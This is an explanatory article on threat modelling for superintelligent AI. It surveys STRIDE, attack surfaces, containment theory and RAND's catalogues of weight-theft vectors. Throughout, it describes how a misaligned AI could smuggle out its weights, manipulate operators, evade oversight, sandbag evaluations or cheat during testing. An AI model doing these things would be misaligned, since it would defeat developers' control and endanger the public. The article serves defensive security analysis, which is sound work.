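# Threat modelling for a superintelligent AI: attacks on and through its model, infrastructure and human operators

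## What a threat model is, and what changes when the system outclasses its testers

A threat model is a structured account of a system's assets, its possible attackers, their routes of attack and the defences against them. Software engineers write threat models while designing a product because, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, adding security then is much cheaper and less risky than adding it later. AI developers, government agencies and research institutes now write them for AI systems too, and some list the AI itself as a possible attacker. The hardest case for the method is superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including attack and persuasion.

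### The basic terms

*Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains the vocabulary of threat modelling using the example of a house. An asset is anything the owner wants to protect, such as jewellery, passports or photographs. An attacker, or adversary, is anyone who threatens an asset, and the guide lists roommates and guests as well as burglars. Roommates have keys, so harm from them is an insider threat, meaning harm from someone or something that already has legitimate access. This part of the example applies most directly to AI.

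NIST's *attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or get data out of it. For the house, these include the doors, the letterbox and the window through which a passer-by can read a letter on the desk. An attack vector is one route, such as picking the back-door lock or talking one's way in as a gas inspector. A trust boundary is a line across which rights change. The front door and the study door are both trust boundaries, because a guest who may sit in the kitchen may not open the filing cabinet in the study.

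*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two academic partners, broadens these terms to fit AI. It counts anything that makes human overseers less effective as an attack vector, even if nobody breaks in. Its trust boundaries mark who may intervene on whom, as well as who may read or change what.

EFF also distinguishes a threat, which is something that might happen, from risk, which is the likelihood that it will. A building can collapse in Stockholm or San Francisco, but earthquakes make that much more likely in San Francisco. A householder can look up the local burglary rate, but nobody has a similar rate for attacks by a system more capable than everyone guarding it. A threat model for superintelligence can therefore list threats long before anyone can estimate how likely they are.

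### Four steps and six categories

There are several schools of threat modelling, and Hernan, Lambert and colleagues warn in *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's approach, that anyone who calls their own method the only right one is mistaken. Most versions share four steps. Adam Shostack, a co-author of that article, turned them into plain questions, listed in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024): what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens the fourth to "a good enough job", which is more honest because Hernan and colleagues concede that the method cannot prove a design secure.

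Threat modelling starts with a drawing of the system, usually a data flow diagram. Circles stand for running processes, rectangles for outside parties such as users, arrows for moving data and dashed lines for trust boundaries. The modeller also notes the assets and the points where data enters and leaves. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, finds that the diagram is often the most critical part of the model. Hernan and colleagues show why with a small sales database. Their first sketch showed data flowing into a store but nobody reading it. Somebody will read the data, and an attacker can target that reader even if the designer considers them out of scope.

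The next step is to list the threats. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist named for the initials of its six categories. Hernan and colleagues pair each category with the security property it breaks. The household examples below continue the one above.

| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | In the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | A burglar poses as a meter reader |
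| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | A roommate alters the shared rent book |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A guest takes cash, and no record shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | A visitor reads a bank letter |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system so that others cannot use it | Availability | A vandal fills the lock with glue |
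| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond one's own | Authorisation | A guest copies the key to the study |

The modeller asks which categories apply to each element of the drawing. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, stored data and data in motion are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A running process is open to all six categories. People and other outside parties are open only to spoofing and repudiation, which seems about right for a customer of a sales system but rather limited for an engineer who can shut down an AI. Ditz and colleagues draw the overseers as a process to reflect their active role. Under the older scheme, this means the modeller considers all six categories for them instead of two.

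Then the team chooses defences. W3C's guide lists four responses to a threat, similar to those project managers use for any risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it and say so. Microsoft advises building defences in layers and designing each one as if the others will fail. A partial defence is still useful if it makes an attack harder or more expensive, or gives the defenders more time.

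The fourth step is to look for what the other three missed. W3C recommends publishing the threat model so that outsiders can find holes in it, and revising it as the system and the attacks change. Microsoft asks for tests that show each defence working. An organisation with a lot to lose may also bring in a red team, a group with permission to attack the system to find its weaknesses. Gaps are often between components. Hernan and colleagues point out that threats frequently appear only when someone connects two systems, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

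### Three surfaces

It helps to split an AI system's attack surface into the model, the infrastructure that runs it and the people who control it.

The model surface covers the training data, the behaviour that results from training, and the inputs the model receives in use. One attack on this surface is data poisoning, which corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. It might also leave a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Ditz and colleagues also include attacks on a finished model through inputs that contain patterns too faint for people to notice.

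Infrastructure means the hardware, software and networks that a model runs on. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, is an attack on infrastructure because the thief has to get at the machines that hold them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in its 2024 report on protecting them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and proposes work on hardware, software, facilities and personnel. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might build and secure superintelligent AI, warns about Chinese-made generators and transformers. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the study predicts that China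 will delay the components needed to repair a damaged data centre.

The people surface consists of the operators, meaning the engineers, overseers, security staff and executives with authority over the AI system. Attackers can bribe or coerce them, deceive them into granting access, or find one who already bears a grudge. Ditz and colleagues think security research has usually neglected these routes. They also point out that human oversight, which regulators such as the European Union require as a safeguard for high-risk AI, makes every overseer with the power to intervene a new target.

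Real attacks seldom stay on one attack surface. Microsoft describes attackers who chain weaknesses together to move from one target to the next. If someone bribes an engineer to copy the model's weights, the attack moves from people to infrastructure.

### The AI as target and as attacker

Ordinary threat modelling treats the system as the target of an attack, but an advanced AI can also be the attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. Misuse occurs when a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, while misalignment occurs when the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.

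An AI can be both attacker and target. DeepMind gives the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious outsider to help it smuggle out its weights. Ditz and colleagues describe an outsider successfully attacking a powerful AI agent, which then tries to evade oversight. A defence designed for one role may do nothing about the other. Encrypting the stored weights, for instance, hinders someone trying to steal them but does little about a running model that already has permission to use the company's internal tools.

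*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies and others who deploy AI where the stakes are high should treat it as an insider risk, because it may have access to classified material, restricted networks and staff with security clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers the comparison with a human insider only half right, because an AI agent has an insider's access but can act at an outsider's scale, in many copies and at machine speed. Existing security frameworks, it argues, tend to assume either many users with few rights or a few trusted people with many. The paper also notes that an AI has no body, so it needs a person's help to get through a secure door behind an employee or read a password in a notebook, which gives it a reason to target people.

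### Which assumptions weaken

All four steps depend on the people who carry them out being roughly a match for the attacker. Microsoft calls thinking like an attacker the most important and most difficult part of threat modelling, says that STRIDE is no substitute for it, and tells readers that they are unlikely to think of every threat on their own. Hernan and colleagues say more bluntly that a model that stops at the obvious threats covers only what its makers know and happen to remember that day, and that the makers have to think like all attackers simultaneously. The usual remedy is to draw on lists of common weaknesses, past incidents and colleagues with different backgrounds. These sources give a fair sample of what a human attacker will try, but only a minimum for a superintelligence, and nobody can say how many threats they leave out.

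W3C instead recommends leaving attackers out of the system diagram. It argues that nobody can cover every attacker and that any assumption about an attacker's limits may leave a gap, whereas designers can describe their own system completely. This is probably the best advice in the ordinary literature for superintelligence, because it does not depend on guessing how clever the attacker is. However, one component of the system is the model, and its makers cannot describe it completely because they cannot read its weights as they would read a program. If the model is misaligned, the attacker is also already in the diagram, while W3C's convention treats attackers as outside it.

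Testers also need to match the attacker's skill, or a passed test means little. Gekker and colleagues report that commercial red teams can stand in for persistent criminal groups and some capable institutions, but that none can fully simulate a top-priority operation by a leading state, the highest of RAND's five grades of attacker. A weak exercise may do harm by giving a false sense of security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and would gain from stricter standards, as the paper discloses. But the finding that no commercial red team can fully simulate the top grade applies to Irregular's own service too, which makes it easier to believe. A superintelligence would by definition be more capable than the people in that top grade.

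Some of the gap is already visible in speed. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports AI agents working 3,600 times faster than humans on specific security tasks and 11 times faster overall. The difference between those figures suggests that the advantage varies greatly by task, and doing known work quickly is different from finding attacks that no human would have found. But either speed advantage is a problem for a defence that waits for a person to notice and respond.

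Unlike a lock, an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, and an evaluator has to rule that out before relying on the score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, approached this with OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. Both checks were sensible, but the first depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and the second on the developer's answers being accurate and complete. A more capable model could undermine the first check even if everyone at the company were honest. METR expected to need considerable further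 work as models improved.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest internal models are safe to release. More than two dozen sources see the gap between AI's power and human control widening. METR has reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

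Most public threat models were written with something less capable than a superintelligence in mind. Gekker and colleagues cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at or near the leading edge, and warn that today's threat models might become obsolete as systems advance. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for facilities with strict partitions and one-way data links, assumes the attackers are advanced nation-states. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, but the dangers TIME picked out from it are also states that steal weights and disrupt data centres. Applying any of these documents to a superintelligence is therefore an extrapolation, and some parts will carry over better than others. The assets, the trust boundaries and the three surfaces are facts about the system, so they stay the same whoever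 attacks it. Estimates of how much effort an attack would take, or how long a defence would hold, carry over less well because they come from experience with human attackers.

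## Theory: what can be known about a more capable attacker

Nobody has yet had to defend a system against a superintelligence, so the earliest work on the problem consists of argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the main difficulty when he tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. The editor John Campbell told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account. Threat modellers face much the same difficulty, because they have to predict what a more intelligent attacker will do.

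Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", where even careful extrapolation ended in the unknowable. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* called the period after that point only "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances. The milder claim is more useful for threat modelling because it leaves open what defenders can still know.

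### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who could predict each of its moves exactly could play those moves and do as well as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, cannot predict its moves exactly. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* adds that this applies only to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone could run a second copy of the program. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a formal impossibility result.

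The programmers still knew that Deep Blue would try to win, and the more they improved it, the surer they could be that it would succeed. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to develop the argument, describes a weak player who watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster and tries to guess each move. The weak player can only pick the move that looks best to them, so in any given position they would make the same guess for either man. Their belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only whom they expect to win.

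A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave in the same way, since nobody can predict one toss but everyone expects about half of a long run to be heads. That is a fair objection to treating the pattern as a sign of intelligence, but a thought experiment from Arbital helps to distinguish an intelligent player from a random one. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, such as 5% each if there are 20 and the spectator has no idea which is best. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks bad, it probably is bad, but if Deep Blue makes one, the spectator has probably missed something.

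All of this assumes that the stronger player has no large blind spots. Experiments in which weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs show that this isn't guaranteed.

### What follows for a list of attacks

A list of attacks is a forecast of the attacker's moves, so it has the same weakness. Attacks are also harder to forecast than chess moves. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can list all 20 of White's opening moves, and the hard part is telling which is best. Nobody has a complete set of rules for what an attacker can do to a company's computers, buildings and staff, so defenders may miss some attacks and rank others wrongly.

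*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) addresses the second problem. It defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The limits on what an AI agent might do are much less clear when it has access to tools, networks and colleagues. Adding people to the threat-modelling team would help, but would not close the gap unless the enlarged team were as capable as the attacker.

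RandomBlue also shows why it is risky to assign each attack a likelihood and treat the result as a forecast. The same likelihoods could describe an attacker who picks routes at random and one who picks whichever route will work, so a team might be right about how often attackers use each route and still be badly wrong about whether this attacker gets in. It also implies that defenders should become more worried when a very capable attacker does something apparently pointless, whereas with human intruders it is often reasonable to blame clumsiness.

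The gaps in a list of human attacks matter most when the attacker surpasses humans in more than speed. Vinge's 1993 essay calls a human-like mind that runs much faster "weak superhumanity", and one that is superior in more than speed "strong superhumanity". He doubts that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A weakly superhuman attacker would mostly do familiar things sooner.

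Vinge argues that speed alone could be enough to escape confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that two years of the prisoner's thinking takes about one minute of the masters' time. He has little doubt that, given some years, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom, and he concludes that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". But the prisoner escapes only if the masters act on the advice, so the example is better evidence of the danger of manipulated operators than of any weakness in technical containment.

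### Bostrom's list of abilities

If defenders cannot list a superintelligence's moves, they might still list the abilities behind them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The uses in the table below come from *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, and the last column applies them to the three attack surfaces.

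| Ability | What the AI could use it for | Consequence for a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Model: the version that attacks may be more capable than the version that people tested |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | All three: an attack may combine steps that look harmless separately |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, influencing decisions, escaping human control | People: operators are targets |
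| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control | Infrastructure: software barriers may fail |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Infrastructure: assumptions about what equipment can do may go out of date |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on its plans | People and infrastructure: the attacker can pay for help and hardware |

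A list of abilities like this should stay useful longer than a list of techniques, because a software update can stop one technique without reducing an attacker's ability to find another. One ability can also help an attacker gain another. The reading guide gives the example of an AI that uses strong research skills to build the social skills it lacks. A poor score on a persuasion test is therefore less reassuring if the same system is very good at AI research.

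According to the guide, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could fall far short of that threshold and still overwhelm one company's security team, so a threat model should take these abilities seriously well before they reach it.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, says that his idea of intelligence is vague. It also points out that the superpowers closely resemble another of his lists, the aims that would be useful to an AI with almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping its goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. This overlap is useful to threat modellers. Arbital makes the related point that people may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals. Computing hardware, money and the AI's own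 weights would help with a very wide range of goals, so defenders can identify them as likely targets without knowing what the attacker ultimately wants.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether much more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. In a review quoted in the reading guide, Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the reading group added that the enormous growth in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years came from accumulated culture and cannot be explained by changes in human intelligence.

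These objections are only partly reassuring, because an AI trained on a large share of human writing starts with much of that culture. But the objections do show that intelligence has to work through something, such as tools, money, permissions or other people. It is therefore worth describing what an AI can reach, even when nobody can say how clever it is.

### Whether a program can check for harm

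*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no general procedure lets a defender determine from an AI's program whether the AI will do harm. The proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

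The proof starts by assuming that a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and any input, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.

1. Take any program T and input I, where T only calculates and cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
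3. Give HaltHarm to the checker. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T stops, so the checker's answer also reveals whether T stops.
4. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They define containment as preventing the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Containment therefore requires answering the harm question, so no general procedure for it exists either.

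The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence and would apply equally to a checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are, for practical purposes, confident in them. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question. The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this only of "total containment", which is closer to what the proof supports.

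The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply a month after the 2021 version. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their specifications require.

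A problem used in the 2021 paper illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is, roughly, the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues describe the five-state case as unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved that case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains impossible to solve.

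The definition of containment is also strict, because the checker must stop everything harmful and allow everything else. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that refuses any program it fails to prove safe within a set time. Provided that its definition of harm was right, this checker would never approve a harmful program and would err only by refusing harmless ones. In practice, it might refuse nearly everything worth running.

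Alfonseca and colleagues have the stronger argument on that practical problem. Formal verification, which means proving programs correct, works on restricted kinds of program and input, and they argue that a machine useful against epidemics or climate change could not accept such restrictions. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but AI agents now routinely write and run code. CSER is right that the theorem does not settle whether a particular AI is secure. But CSER's examples come from software that people wrote to be understood, so they offer little evidence that anyone can verify a large neural network. It also accepts that a program may be predictable in principle and still have unintended consequences in practice.

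### Limits that do not depend on intelligence

Some defences do not require anyone to predict what the attacker will do. Arbital says the unpredictability argument may fail in a very simple and sufficiently closed domain, because people may already know the best possible play. A child who has learned the right replies in noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent, however intelligent. Even in chess, Deep Blue could not win with only a king left, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

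Data transfer offers a comparable limit for AI systems. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and that the only link out of the facility has a physical cap of 1 megabit per second. A terabyte is a trillion bytes and each byte is eight bits, so the time needed to move the weights is:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the same transfer would take about four and a half hours. The calculation does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. A mind like the one in Vinge's example, thinking a million times faster than a person, would still need 185 days over the capped link, equivalent to about 500,000 years at its speed of thought. This assumes that the link is the only channel through which the data can leave. If so, a cap gives the defenders months to notice a theft. *SL5 Standard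 for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes a cap among its requirements for this reason.

The cap protects the weights because they are large, but it does much less to protect the people who read what the system writes. One megabit per second allows roughly 40 pages of plain text every second, and a message that deceives an engineer might be a single paragraph. The cap also would not prevent a misaligned AI from doing damage inside the facility.

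Some limits also depend more than others on the attacker being less skilled than the defender. A file permission restricts what a program can do, but software enforces it, and a better hacker may find a flaw in that software. A guard restricts who enters a building, but someone may persuade the guard to let them in. A cap built into the hardware is firmer than either, provided that the hardware works as its designers believe. That assumption needs checking like any other part of the threat model, even though the arithmetic based on the cap is certain.

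### Modelling by asset, access and limit

These arguments strengthen the case for W3C's advice to describe the system instead of the attacker. A team protecting model weights can start by recording where every copy is, then work out which people and programs can read each one and how much data each of them could move in a day. The answers may be wrong, but they concern the team's own equipment and staff, which it can inspect.

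Known techniques are still worth listing, partly because they are good tests of a defence. If a defence fails against an attack that human criminals already use, it will almost certainly fail against a superintelligence, which could use the same attack. Stopping that attack is much weaker evidence that the defence would hold, since a superintelligence would have other options. Red-team results therefore deserve more weight when the red team gets in.

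People are the hardest attack surface to treat this way. For persuasion, theory has no equivalent of the bandwidth calculation, and nobody knows how convincing an argument could become. But an organisation can limit what any one person can do alone, and then assume in its threat model that an attacker will persuade that person.

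## Expert catalogues of attacks by people on weights, secrets and infrastructure

Lists of attacks by people are already long, and they set only a minimum for what a superintelligence might try. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors for stealing a model's weights, sorts them into nine categories and estimates which grades of attacker could use each one. It also describes five levels of security, one for each grade. A second RAND report and a draft security standard, both from 2026, build on this framework.

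RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the expense of making a model. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. To run a stolen model, the thief needs to know its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and pay for computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The report's 38 vectors cover theft and leave out data poisoning and attacks that corrupt a model or put it out of action.

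### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades each operation by the people, time, money and existing access behind it, and calls the result its operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
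| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top priority of one of the most capable states |

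An attacker at OC1, the lowest grade, starts with no infrastructure and no access to the target. Attackers at OC5, the highest, have state-level infrastructure, access that took decades to develop, legal cover and the means to intercept communications. They also have a thousand times as many people as an OC1 attacker and a million times the budget. One country can run operations at several grades. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations those powers care about most.

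RAND's OC3 category includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate and much more access. RAND grouped them because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what it would take to stop each grade of attacker. RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or at least most of them. For SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system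 could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### From weights to secrets

The weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but much of what a rival would want to know is in researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND framework to these secrets. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before publication would not have had a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

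Such insights are valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same hardware achieved about 2.8 times as much each year as the year before (2^(12/8)). A thief still needs computers, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

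Insights are also harder to protect. A bandwidth cap can delay the theft of terabytes of data for months, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI could be passed on in a casual conversation. The experts saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

### Nine categories of attack

Both RAND reports use the same nine categories. The last two columns count the attack vectors that each report lists.

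| Category | What the attacker does | 2024, weights | 2026, insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Makes a machine follow the attacker's commands instead of its owner's | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Uses a password, key or other credential that belongs to a legitimate user | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | Defeats the mechanism that decides who may see what | 4 | 2 |
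| Bypassing access control | Finds a path that the mechanism does not cover, such as a forgotten copy | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits something that only AI systems have, such as training data or a model's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Watches, listens or connects from somewhere the owner did not expect | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Reaches the equipment or workplace in person, by stealth or by force | 7 | 9 |
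| Supply chain attacks | Compromises a supplier, product or piece of software that the target relies on | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Gets information or help from people through payment, pressure or deception | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 38 | 44 |

The first four categories, mostly ordinary computer security, shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the last four grew from 18 to 29. These totals do not measure how often attackers use each category, but the shift makes sense for an asset that people discuss in meetings and draw on whiteboards. Both lists cover attacks on and through the model less fully, with only five AI-specific vectors each.

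Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six of their vectors as new. Two involve people: former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through apparently innocent conversation. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, from inside it or over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is data poisoning that makes a model leak secrets later.

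They describe the other 38 as inherited from the 2024 report, but the two published tables match less closely than that suggests. About 30 vectors appear in both under the same or similar names. Eight from 2024 are missing, though the team may have merged some of them into broader entries, and eight others appear for the first time but aren't marked as new. The categories stayed the same, partly because the team chose to keep them, but they are still probably a better foundation for a threat model than the individual vectors, which changed considerably in two years.

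There are real cases of many of the vectors, including some that sound far-fetched. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952. The CIA and its German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a technology company whose customers trusted its equipment. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country. These attacks were not aimed at AI, but they show that states use many methods besides hacking.

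### How the experts produced their scores

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its account of the method, or 31 according to its conclusion. They included government security specialists, staff from leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. An attack vector qualified for the list if the researchers found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented judged it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

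The experts then helped score each vector for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of whether one operation of that grade could use the vector successfully against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs other methods to reach them. Where a vector targets a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had it.

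Because of these definitions, the scores give little information about a laboratory with much better security than the average company, and they may understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If one operation had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations would succeed is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a defender can learn from each one and several may fail for the same reason. But RAND also points out that the overall risk rises with the number of attempts, and an attacker that could run many copies of itself could make many attempts.

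RAND describes its published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. They agreed fairly well about digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3, but much less about physical attacks, suppliers and human intelligence, and about OC4 and OC5. This makes it harder to extrapolate from the scores to a superintelligence, because the experts agreed least about the attackers that most resemble it.

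For the smaller 2026 panel, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco over two days in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. Participants received worksheets two weeks before the workshop, and the team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The team reports that the experts rated, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences to find security levels that looked too weak or too strict.

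Scores made from yes-or-no answers probably measure agreement more than difficulty. If 16 of 20 experts consider one attack barely possible and 16 consider another easy, both could receive the same score. Outsiders also cannot check the results as they can for the 2024 report. The team refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about how to separate secrets from one another, and their own report's list of tables has no entry for the scores.

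The mix of people on the panel also matters. Three participants were specialists in human intelligence, but only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether expensive physical defences, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals, were necessary, while intelligence experts mostly considered them essential against states. A panel of 20 cannot settle whether the intelligence experts know about attacks that never became public or overestimate the methods they know best.

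Neither team claims to have found every attack. RAND assumes in its 2024 report that states have methods still unknown to security experts, and notes that a list drawn from detected attacks will miss undetected ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask organisations to treat their catalogue as a starting point.

### What worried the experts most

In 2026, the experts ranked human intelligence as their highest-priority category. They were especially concerned about employees who give away secrets by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the open culture of AI research makes this worse, because researchers are used to discussing their work and may not realise which details are secret. The specialists on the panel may have raised the category's ranking. But the earlier panel, which considered a file on a server, had also agreed that insiders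 were a major risk.

The experts also judged several routes feasible for attackers at every grade from OC1 up: exposed passwords and keys, wrongly configured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and compromised software from suppliers. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill. Compromising a hardware supplier is much harder, and the experts thought it largely beyond OC1 and OC2.

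Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that tested one of the easy routes. At 46 companies in eight countries, authorised testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment suggests that an attacker may not need advanced methods, although the companies were not AI laboratories with state-level security.

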